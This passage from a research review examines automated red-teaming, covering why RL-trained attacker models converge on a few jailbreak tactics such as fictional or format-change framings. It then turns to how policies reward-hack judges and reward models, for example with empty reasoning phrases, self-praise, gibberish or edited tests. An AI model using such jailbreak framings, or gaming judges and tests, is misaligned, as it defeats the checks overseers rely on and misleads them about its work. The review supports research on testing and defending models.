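A further experiment suggests that the improvement came more from the samples than from the goals. When Beutel and colleagues kept the goal rewards but dropped the reward for closeness to the samples, variety fell to nearly the level of plain reinforcement learning. When they did the reverse, much of the variety remained. They trained only one attacker per configuration, so small differences mean little, but this gap was large.

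The goal rewards failed because the attacker could score well without meeting its goals. In this task, the reward for success was the average of the score on the goal's criterion and the moderation classifier's score, so an attack that ignored its goal could still get half the maximum by provoking any kind of unsafe reply. The attackers mostly did this, even though their prompts contained thousands of goals. Judged by the goals' own criteria, the single-attempt attacker succeeded 15 per cent of the time and the multi-attempt attackers 3 per cent.

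The second task was indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in outside material that the target reads, such as a web page, to make it do something the user didn't ask for. No general classifier can recognise when this has happened, because a reply that is right for one request may be wrong for another. Each goal's own criterion was therefore the only measure of success.

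Here the attacker trained on goals and samples kept almost all of the overall variety, 0.21 compared with 0.23 for the untrained model, while success rose from 2 to 32 per cent. Some of that variety is automatic, because an attack that must produce a particular link or answer usually has to mention it. Variety of style fell from 0.78 to 0.56, and in the printed examples the attacker wrote almost the same attack on its first and tenth attempts at a goal.

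The attacker that had five attempts and a reward for different styles reached a style score of 0.62, although the margin of error for the single-attempt attacker was 0.15. The effect is clearer in the first task, where the same reward raised the score from 0.31 to 0.48.

Beutel and colleagues' version of the curiosity method compared each attack only with the last ten batches, so it couldn't suffer from an ever-growing history. Yet the trained attacker had only a third of the untrained model's overall variety. The study used different models, targets and weights from the earlier ones, and it also measured a finished attacker's output on new goals instead of everything written during training. A method can produce a varied collection of attacks during training and still end with a fairly narrow attacker.

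### A general-purpose attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from the chip company NVIDIA, takes the use of many goals further. The researchers wanted an attacker that could pursue goals it hadn't seen before, given a description in ordinary language. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. They held out other goals for testing, including producing malware and writing code that imports software packages that don't exist.

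A larger model expanded each goal into specific examples and ways of disguising a request. Each of the 36,220 training prompts combined a goal, an example and a disguise, with an instruction to use all three. A judge model then answered a set of yes-or-no questions about the target's reply. In the best-performing scheme, the reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for an output with no readable attack.

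On the training goals, the best attacker succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the same model without training. On the held-out goals, where garak's own detectors judged success, the trained attacker succeeded 29 per cent of the time and the untrained model 21 per cent. A different attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 38 per cent on the held-out goals. For some of those goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then fell, while success on the training goals kept rising until the third pass. The NVIDIA researchers suggest that the attacker was overfitting to the training goals. The 15 goals on the list were also less varied than they might appear, since 12 of them concern offensive, threatening, flirtatious or sexual language.

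Training did not make the attacks more diverse. The researchers measured the average similarity between successful attacks for each goal, and the untrained model's attacks were, on average, slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. This loss is mild compared with the collapse that Beutel and colleagues found under plain reinforcement learning. But the prompts for a goal already differed in their examples and disguises, so an attacker that always wrote the same attack for a given prompt could still score well on diversity. The measure would miss the kind of narrowing that Tava found among attacks for the same request.

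The more successful trained attackers were also more diverse, which seems to contradict the usual trade-off between success and diversity. The diversity measure includes only successful attacks, and an attacker that succeeds on more prompts contributes attacks built from more of the examples and disguises, which may explain the result. The published comparison covers the best attacker for each of three training targets, with one run each, so it can't establish a general relationship.

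Earlier trials with a single goal produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. Some attackers copied the example in their prompt. The malware attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, because garak's detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The multi-goal attackers showed little of this behaviour. However, the NVIDIA researchers had also changed the judge, so the improvement might be due to the new judge being harder to fool. They report no diversity scores for the single-goal attackers.

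### When a diversity reward made training fail

The NVIDIA researchers then added a reward for diversity. In one configuration, success on the training goals fell slightly, success on the held-out goals rose, and the successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. The researchers read the attacks but could not identify anything new about them. When they added the same reward to their best configuration, training failed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. They describe this as an unexplained collapse and suggest that other settings might prevent it. They do not report whether the failed attacker's outputs had also become alike.

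The design of the diversity reward may explain this. The reward was higher the less a new attack resembled a fixed set written by the untrained model, and it ignored the attacker's own earlier attacks. A policy could therefore earn it by repeating one kind of attack that was very different from the reference set. This design is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's reward for closeness to varied samples, and it also conflicts with the KL penalty.

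The weighting of the two rewards may also have mattered. They counted equally, and the paper's appendix lists the reward for a successful attack in these runs as 0.2, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best scheme. If the lower figure is right, the attacker could have earned more reward for being different than for succeeding.

### What follows from the goal and what from the reward

Training on a single goal seems to account for much of the narrowing in subject matter. When any toxic reply earns the reward, the attacker can settle on whichever subject produces one most easily. Adding goals to the prompt does not change this if the attacker can earn the reward without meeting them, as the unsafe-reply task showed. In the injection task, where the attacker had to meet the goals to earn the reward, it kept about nine tenths of the untrained model's overall variety. The comparison is imperfect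 because the tasks differed and both attackers were also rewarded for staying near varied samples.

A reward that counts only success better explains the narrowing of tactics. The narrowing occurred in the injection task even though the goals remained varied and binding, and a reward for different styles partly reversed it in the other task. The MIT and DiveR-CT experiments also support this explanation. Their attackers had only one goal, to elicit toxic text, yet a reward for novelty restored most of the measured variety, so a single goal doesn't make collapse inevitable. Samplers that aim to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward change the same part of the objective without adding a novelty term.

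None of these studies varied the number of binding goals and the novelty reward separately with everything else fixed, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to each. A novelty reward also can't recover differences that its similarity measure doesn't detect. In the OpenAI comparison, the curiosity method's attacks scored four times as high on overall variety as those from plain reinforcement learning, but Beutel and colleagues read the curiosity method's attacks and found them fairly uniform.

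## Co-training an attacker and a defender: where the narrowing begins

In the experiments described so far, the target stayed fixed while the attacker learned, so an attack that worked once kept working. In co-training, the attacker and defender take turns learning, each against the latest version of the other. Once the defender learns to refuse the attacker's most common attack, the attacker should have to find a new one and so keep its attacks varied. But co-training could also narrow the attacks, because a defender that refuses most of them leaves only a few that still work, and the attacker may converge on those.

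Published results differ on whether co-training narrows the attacker's range. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that attacks tend to become less varied, while Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, report that training against a changing defender kept them varied.

### Microsoft's evidence of collapse

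Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft train the attacker in two stages. In the first, only the attacker trains, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, it faces a 7-billion-parameter defender, and the two take turns training, ten steps each, for up to 500 steps. The attacker needs the first stage because when both models began untrained, the defender soon dominated, since refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones.

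GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It scores the defender's reply for how well it fulfils the harmful request, and the attack for coherence, faithfulness to the request and compliance with the strategy in the attacker's instructions. Half of the defender's training requests are benign, and it earns reward for answering them helpfully, so it can't do well by refusing everything. In the plotted co-training run, the attacker's reward started high, fell as the defender improved, and levelled off after about 500 steps.

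Most of the evidence for collapse comes from other runs, in which the defender did not learn. The researchers trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. The first had no countermeasure, the second received an entropy bonus, and for the third, the researchers rescaled each update so that changes that raised entropy offset changes that lowered it. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test request.

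| | No countermeasure | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (higher means more repetition) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the attackers without the bonus almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The bonus added documentaries, training courses and consultancy work, but each attack still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. The bonus also lowered the attackers' success rate by about ten points, and when the researchers raised its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, the attacker's output became incoherent.

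Because the table has no row for an untrained attacker, it shows that the countermeasures did little but not how much variety training had removed. Token entropy fell steadily during training without a countermeasure, although an attacker's wording can become less varied while it keeps several strategies. The judge's score for following the given strategy may also have reduced variety, since the attacker always had the same instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest varying those instructions but did not try it. They report no diversity scores for co-training itself.

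### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Stanford, use self-play, a form of co-training in which one model plays both sides. As the attacker, the model rewrites plain requests. It has to disguise the harmful half of the 26,000 requests and make the benign half look suspicious. The same model then answers each rewritten request under a defender's instructions. Before each move, it writes out reasoning that the other role does not see.

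A classifier scores the exchange. The attacker earns points when the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a benign request, and the defender loses the same number. The attacker also earns points if its rewrite of a harmful request is still harmful, or its rewrite of a benign request is still benign.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8 per cent more varied than this attacker's, as measured by embedding similarity. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of the attacks from the attacker trained alone, while none exceeded 30 per cent in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play.

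This gap in tactics is much larger than the gap in embedding distance, and it is the best evidence that a changing defender can keep an attacker's attacks varied. But a changing defender was not enough by itself. When the researchers removed the private reasoning and kept the rest of the self-play, the attacks became the least varied of all, including those of the attacker trained alone.

The attacker trained alone had also stopped following its instructions. It wrote variants of a disinformation campaign for unrelated requests, and the share of rewrites that kept the original intent fell to about 60 per cent. Half the requests were benign, so an attacker that made every request harmful would score 50 per cent on this measure. Its attacks may therefore have narrowed partly for the same reason as in Beutel and colleagues' unsafe-reply task, where the attacker could earn reward without meeting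 its goals.

The attacker trained alone also kept a high success rate, while the self-play attacker succeeded less often as the defender improved. This may explain some of the difference in variety, because an attacker that succeeds less often has had less chance to concentrate on what works.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for self-play. They assume that a plain refusal always scores zero, so a defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. If some prompt still led to a harmful reply, which scores below zero, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore be safe against every prompt. The argument depends on the attacker being able to switch to any prompt that works.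 Training does not guarantee this, because an attacker that has stopped sampling a kind of prompt never learns that it would succeed.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) also describes an attacker trained against changing defenders. It is trained by self-play against a collection of different defenders, mostly to find prompt injections. OpenAI says the attacker has to find stronger and more diverse attacks as the defenders become more robust. Training against several defenders at once could plausibly add variety, since they may not all share a weakness. The announcement gives success rates but no measure of diversity and no comparison with an attacker trained against a single defender.

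### The group-relative advantage

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the collapse to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm they used to train their attacker. Other groups had avoided using GRPO to train attackers. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacker and a defender jointly with rewards from pairwise comparisons. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this group had found GRPO unstable.

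GRPO weights each attack by its group-relative advantage. In a group of G attacks with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attack i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The larger the advantage in magnitude, the more strongly the update raises or lowers the probabilities of the attack's tokens. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20 per cent in one update.

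If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a share p of the group succeeds, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If 1 attack in 16 succeeds, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful attack then gets (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87, and each failed attack gets −0.0625 / 0.242, or about −0.26.

| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
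|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Early in training, when most attacks fail, the update therefore reinforces an isolated success very strongly. In three co-training runs that Tava examined, groups with a single success supplied 45 to 66 per cent of all the positive advantage in the first three updates. Their share fell to 2 to 8 per cent in the last three updates, yet the attacks were still growing more alike. Rare successes may have set the direction of the narrowing early on, but they can't explain why it continued.

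The last row of the table matters once the attacker has a favourite exploit that works reliably. Suppose 15 of the 16 attacks in a group use it and succeed, and the other tries something else. If that attack fails, its advantage is −3.87. If it succeeds, all 16 rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update. Such a group can therefore only make trying something else less likely, even if the alternative would work half the time.

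Bullwinkel and colleagues use graded scores and groups of eight or fewer attacks, and they calculate an advantage for each kind of reward separately, then combine them. Their numbers therefore differ from these, but each attack's advantage still depends on how it compares with the rest of its group.

### Reproducing the loss of variety

Tava, also at Microsoft, tried to reproduce the collapse with a different defender and a criterion fixed in advance. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained as attackers, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark decided which attacks had succeeded, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. The loss had nearly the same form as Bullwinkel and colleagues', but its KL penalty had a twentieth of the weight, which left the attacker much freer to move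 away from its starting model.

The defender learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each successful attack, the preferred reply was a short refusal and the other was the harmful answer the attack had produced. Each round had two attacker updates and one defender update. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each, so each attacker had 24 updates and each defender had 12.

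After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that played no part in its training. If d_b(u) is the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks for request b after u updates, attack diversity retention is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

with both sums over the same requests. In the first run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, which gives an ADR of 0.64. Because ADR compares only attacks for the same request, it does not register whether attacks for different requests share a pattern.

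A run counted as having lost variety if its ADR and the whole 95 per cent confidence interval were below 0.75 and its attacker had become more successful. None of the three runs met this criterion after four or eight rounds, but all of them did after twelve, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63.

In the first two runs, ADR rose before it declined. It reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. In the third, it began near its starting level, at 1.01, and then fell. A researcher who had stopped after two updates might have concluded that reinforcement learning makes attackers more varied.

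Meanwhile the attackers became far more effective. At the start, their first attack on a request fooled the untrained defender at most 4 per cent of the time. At the final check, it fooled the same untrained defender on 85, 58 and 77 per cent of the requests. The defender in training was not keeping up, since the attackers' median success rate against its current version rose from about 4 per cent in the first three updates to 40 per cent in the last three.

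The favoured strategy also changed. Early on, 53 per cent of successful attacks asked for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and 14 per cent used a hypothetical or fictional frame. By the end, the hypothetical frame accounted for 63 per cent and changes of format for 16 per cent. The final mix varied widely between runs, though. In the first run, 79 per cent of successes used the hypothetical frame, compared with 32 per cent in the third, where three other strategies had between 17 and 30 per cent each. Both runs had the same final ADR, so ADR can't distinguish an attacker that has settled on one strategy from one that writes much the same attack under several.

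Some of the measured loss comes from the attacks' growing length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The confidence intervals were still below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the loss remained but would no longer have met the criterion. The result also looks somewhat firmer than it is because Tava ended the runs, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three had fallen below the threshold. Tava never scored the attackers on the requests set aside for the final test.

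### Six places where narrowing could begin

The reproduction could not show what caused the loss, because every run used the same procedure. In the tracing study, Tava considers six possible origins:

- The defender learns to refuse attacks that used to work, which leaves the attacker with fewer that still do.
- Some attacks work better than others even against an unchanged defender, and any method that follows success will drift towards them. Tava calls this the success edge.
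- Each update makes successful attacks more probable, so the next batch contains more of them, and the effect compounds.
- Each update uses at most 512 attacks, chosen at random, and the choice may over-represent some kinds.
- A few very large updates may push the attacker into a narrow region from which it recovers slowly.
- The measure itself may fall for another reason, such as longer attacks.

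To separate these, Tava did three new runs of 24 updates each, with the same seed and training requests. The first repeated the co-training, the second kept the defender frozen in its untrained state, and the third halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Tava also reanalysed the records of the three earlier runs.

Choosing 512 attacks at random made almost no difference. The chosen attacks were 0.98 to 1.01 times as varied as all valid attacks for the same requests. In the earlier runs, their mix of strategies differed from that of all usable attacks by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

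The narrowing did not require large updates either. In the co-trained and frozen-defender runs, the average KL divergence from the starting model was usually below 3 but occasionally jumped into the hundreds or thousands. The run at half the learning rate had no such jumps, yet it lost 29.5 per cent of its spread. The jumps may still have sped up the narrowing, because the frozen-defender run narrowed first and had the largest jumps, which came in its first two updates.

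Longer attacks explain part of the fall in ADR, but how much varies by run. Adjusting for length raised the final ADR from 0.71 to 0.84 in the run at half the learning rate, recovering about half the loss, but only from 0.52 to 0.57 in the run with a frozen defender. Most attacks were long by then, so few short ones were left to compare. All these distances come from one encoder, and Tava did not check them with another.

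### Freezing the defender

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender than against one that was learning, so the defender's learning does not explain the narrowing. Success in the table is the share of attacks that fooled the untrained defender, regardless of which defender the attacker had trained against.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
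| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

After 12 updates, the co-trained attacker was far more varied than the one facing a frozen defender. After 24, the difference was only 0.033, and its confidence interval included zero. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. Halving the learning rate delayed it further, but also slowed the attacker's progress, which may explain much of the extra delay.

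Differences in success rate explain only part of the early gap in ADR between the co-trained and frozen-defender runs. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40 to 50 per cent of attacks succeeded, the average ADR was 0.93 for the co-trained attacker and 0.68 with a frozen defender. At success rates of 70 per cent or more, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51. The comparison at the lower success rates is based on few data, with at most four checkpoints from each run.

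The early gap also depends on which co-trained run is compared with the frozen-defender run. The new run was the most varied of the four that Tava trained with an adapting defender. After 12 updates, the other three were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The frozen-defender run was 0.40 below the new run but only 0.27 below the average of all four. It was still well below each of them, but it is a single run, and chance differences between runs can be large. The new co-trained run and the frozen-defender run had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point.

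This result may not extend to co-training with a stronger defender. Each defender update used at most 64 pairs from successful attacks and took about 12 optimisation steps. The defender learned to prefer refusals on the pairs it had just seen, but 57 to 65 per cent of attacks still succeeded in the last four updates of the co-trained run, compared with 51 to 67 per cent against a frozen defender. Training puts little pressure on an attacker to abandon an attack that the defender fails to stop, so Tava's experiment is a weak test of the case for co-training.

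The defender in Liu and colleagues' study did reduce the attacker's success, which may be why their attacker stayed more varied. This is a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues trained on thousands of requests, whereas Tava used the same 96 in every update of a run. Their attacker reasoned privately before writing and earned reward for staying faithful to the request. Their algorithm also compared rewards across the whole batch for each role, so an attack was compared with attacks for other requests as well as those for the same request.

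The length of training may also matter. If Tava had stopped after 12 updates, the result would have agreed with that of Liu and colleagues, who found a varied attacker when the defender adapted and a narrow one when it did not. In their study the gap lasted until the end of training, but the two training schedules have no common unit, so it is unclear whether their attacker trained for long enough to narrow.

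### Successful attacks were already alike

The attacks narrowed without any change in the defender, so the narrowing probably begins between the judge's decision and the next batch of attacks. At each update of the three earlier runs, Tava compared the successful attacks with all valid attacks for the same requests. The successful ones were closer together in all 72 updates. In the new runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 0.70 to 0.93 times that of the full set.

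The smaller number of successful attacks does not explain this, because a random sample has the same expected average distance as the full set. The difference was already present in the first batch, which the attacker wrote before any training, so certain kinds of attack were more likely to succeed from the beginning. The 72 comparisons are weaker evidence than 72 independent ones would be, because they come from only three attackers and each update builds on the one before.

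Tava then tested whether attacks did better when they resembled an earlier success. For each new attack, the analysis found the most similar attack on the same request in the previous batch. In updates 2 to 12, attacks whose nearest predecessor had succeeded did better than the others by 13 to 14 percentage points. The advantage was the same with a frozen defender as with a learning one. In the co-trained run, it was 14.1 points just after a defender update and 12.7 points when the defender had not changed, so the defender was evidently not closing off the attacks that had just worked.

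In the last four updates of the co-trained run, 83 to 88 per cent of the attacks began with the same four words. The range was 80 to 92 per cent with a frozen defender and 62 to 77 per cent at half the learning rate. Attacks for different requests had also grown more alike, so the attacker was using much the same pattern for all of them.

Attacks without the common opening still worked. In the last six updates of the co-trained run, they succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for attacks that used it. With a frozen defender, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. A person red-teaming the defender would want to know about an attack that works half the time, but GRPO makes that attack less likely if the rest of the group does slightly better. At the co-trained run's success rates, if 14 attacks in a group use the common opening and 2 do not, the average advantage is about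 +0.03 for the 14 and −0.18 for the 2. The recorded averages were similar. Between updates 17 and 21, they were near zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the other attacks.

This fits an account in which an initial difference in success gives training a direction and the reward then amplifies it. The general argument for why reward maximisation concentrates a policy also predicts this. The amplification is less certain. Tava did not measure whether an update made a fixed set of attacks more probable, which would be the most direct check. A weaker check is whether strategies over-represented among the successes become more common in the next batch, as the account predicts. The correlation between over-representation and this increase was only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs, but 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the new runs. The strategy labels are coarse and may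 miss changes within a strategy, but the earlier runs give the account little support.

Training could also account for some of the favourite attack's higher success rate, because an attacker that writes one kind of attack thousands of times may get better at it. But practice can't explain why the successes in the first batch were already alike.

It is also unclear whether the attacker's most common pattern exploits a gap in Phi-4-mini's training or a classifier that is too ready to count replies to hypothetical questions as harmful. A single classifier judged every attack, and no person checked its decisions. Tava suggests having another judge and a human review the same attacks.

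Both of Tava's studies are single-author preprints, and neither changes the reward. Both Tava and Bullwinkel et al. propose adding a reward for attacks that differ from others in the group or from earlier ones. Novelty rewards restored much of the measured variety in attacks against fixed targets. If a novelty reward also restored variety in co-training, at the same success rate, that would be the first direct evidence that rewarding only success causes the narrowing there.

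## Policies that learn to satisfy a reward model or an automatic judge

Researchers built attackers on purpose in the red-teaming experiments, but developers can also produce one by accident when they use reinforcement learning to make a language model more useful. When no simple program can check the answers, the reward often comes from a reward model, which is trained to score outputs, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers can also prompt a language model to judge each answer against a reference answer.

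Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The score from a reward model or automatic judge reflects both quality and bias, which is anything else that raises the score, such as length or flattery. The policy is trained only on the total, so a point gained from bias counts as much as a point gained from quality. An output that scores high without being good is an exploit, and a policy that learns to produce such outputs is in effect an attacker. The same is true of a prover trained only on a verifier's score.

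Collapse is easy to confuse with over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Collapse onto empty answers also destroys quality, but quality can fall while the answers remain varied.

### Falling quality without collapse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave over-optimisation its usual definition in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained policies to score well on a "proxy" reward model and measured quality with a separate "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. As a policy moved away from its starting model, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the early gain as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

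Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty can still keep a policy from going past the point where the gold score starts to fall.

The gold score is an average, so it doesn't measure whether the answers have become alike. A policy could answer every question differently and still get worse because all its answers had grown too long. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Many of the answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In a test with a gold reward model, these policies produced a pair of answers that the proxy misranked for only 7.6 per cent of new prompts.

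To make the exploit visible, Wang and colleagues added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. They tested four such biases on each of two tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the total score kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. A model rewarded for praising its own answers scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

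This model had clearly adopted an exploit, but it could add a sentence of self-praise to any answer, so the rest of its text may have stayed varied. The experiment also doesn't show how many exploits a policy would find, because each run had only one planted bias.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a much clearer collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions. A 72-billion-parameter judge compared each answer with a reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

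The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. For 94.26 per cent of them, the model's whole answer was the same short phrase, which introduced reasoning but contained none. Twelve similar phrases made up most of the rest. The judge marked about 90 per cent of these empty answers correct. The paper does not count exploits, but its list of outputs is close to a count, and every phrase on the list is of the same type.

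The judge had other weaknesses that the policy did not end up using. On a set of school arithmetic problems, it accepted a lone punctuation mark as the answer 86 to 91 per cent of the time, almost as often as it accepted the empty phrases.

The training objective included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.01, so the penalty was small compared with the reward. If the starting model would have given the favourite phrase as its whole answer once in a million tries, the penalty for using it 94 per cent of the time would be about 0.14 per answer, while the average reward was about 0.9. This comparison is rough because the researchers also rescaled the rewards.

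Huang, Zeng and colleagues report two types of empty answer in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a small language model, fine-tuned as a verifier, rechecked the answers that the program rejected. On a fixed set of answers, this verifier recognised 62 per cent of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49 per cent before fine-tuning, and made fewer false acceptances relative to correct ones.

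The improved verifier did worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply and diverged from the score that GPT-4o gave the same model's answers, which fell steeply towards the end. The verifier without fine-tuning did not cause this divergence. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, so a developer who watched only for shrinking answers could have missed the gibberish.

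Huang, Zeng and colleagues then tested 13 types of fake answer on several verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35 per cent of the answers that opened with an unsupported claim to know the answer was right, but only 11 per cent of the gibberish answers. So the policy had not simply found the types that worked best on average. The researchers do not report a share for either of the two main exploits or count how many exploits the policy found.

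### How a less reliable exploit can win

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come closest to a count and explain why policies often settle on an exploit other than the most reliable one. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the production rate and the acceptance rate by 256, the number of answers in a training step, to get the exploit's "exposure", which is the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start of training.

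In one run, the starting policy produced two types of fake answer at these rates:

| Type of answer | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority for an answer it doesn't give | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Claims a proof it doesn't give | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The judge accepted the false proof more often, but the policy exploited the claim of authority first.

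The main experiment consisted of 36 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 types of fake answer. These were so rare in the model's ordinary output (19 in 174,760 answers) that the researchers had to plant them by fine-tuning. They counted a type as exploited when the rate of judge-accepted wrong answers of that type rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

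Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. Ten of these runs had one exploited type, and two had two. The first type exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest acceptance rate in only six. As rewards make the leading type more frequent, it leaves less room in each batch for the others.

A more successful fake answer can still replace the most common one. Training again used GRPO. If a fake answer that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time fills nearly the whole group, the average reward is also about 0.61, so that answer has almost no advantage on average. An answer accepted 90 per cent of the time still has a positive average advantage, provided the policy still produces it.

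Lyu and colleagues saw both outcomes with this pair of exploits. In one run, the false proof began to spread 20 steps after the claim of authority did and had replaced it by the end. In the other, the false proof had disappeared from the policy's output, so it could not take over. Counting only the final exploit would therefore miss earlier ones.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved about 17 per cent of the time. On such problems, an accepted fake answer is often the only success in its group, and it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy problems.

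These counts include only the 14 types the researchers were looking for, since they could not detect others. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned models. But exposure also predicted the first exploit in all six further runs, which had just two planted types at 3 to 3.8 per cent of the data.

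Fine-tuning may also explain a contrast that Khalifa, Khan and colleagues found in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where the reward came from software tests. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen examples of cheating during fine-tuning cheated only by changing the tests. A 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone changed the definition of the problem instead, and its outputs were more varied. The models also differed in size, so this is weak evidence that fine-tuning caused the difference.

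### Training a policy to find bad answers

Waiting for an ordinary policy to stumble on an exploit is a slow way to test a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues therefore trained an attacker to look for answers that the target reward model overrates. They used a second reward model as a rough check on quality, and gave the attacker the reward

R = R₁ − λ · R₂ if R₁ > T, and R = R₁ − C otherwise

Here R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and the constant C ensures that an answer scoring below T always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 1 with both gets −9.

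Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the worse of two answers. Human raters judged 100, 83 and 79 per cent of the attacks successful, respectively. A large language model judged only 24 per cent of the attacks on the second reward model successful, which suggests that the attacks may have fooled this judge too.

The published examples show a different exploit for each reward model. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one of the last two models did not work on the other, so these exploits seem to be specific to individual reward models.

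The paper doesn't report how many exploits the attacker found for each target or any measure of diversity, but its retraining results are an indirect sign of narrowing. Reward models retrained on about 1,000 of the attacks did best, and adding more made them worse. The researchers suspect that the attacks were not very diverse and that the reward models overfitted to them.

### New attacks after a repair

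To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with a good ordinary answer and marked the ordinary answer as preferred. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original data, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

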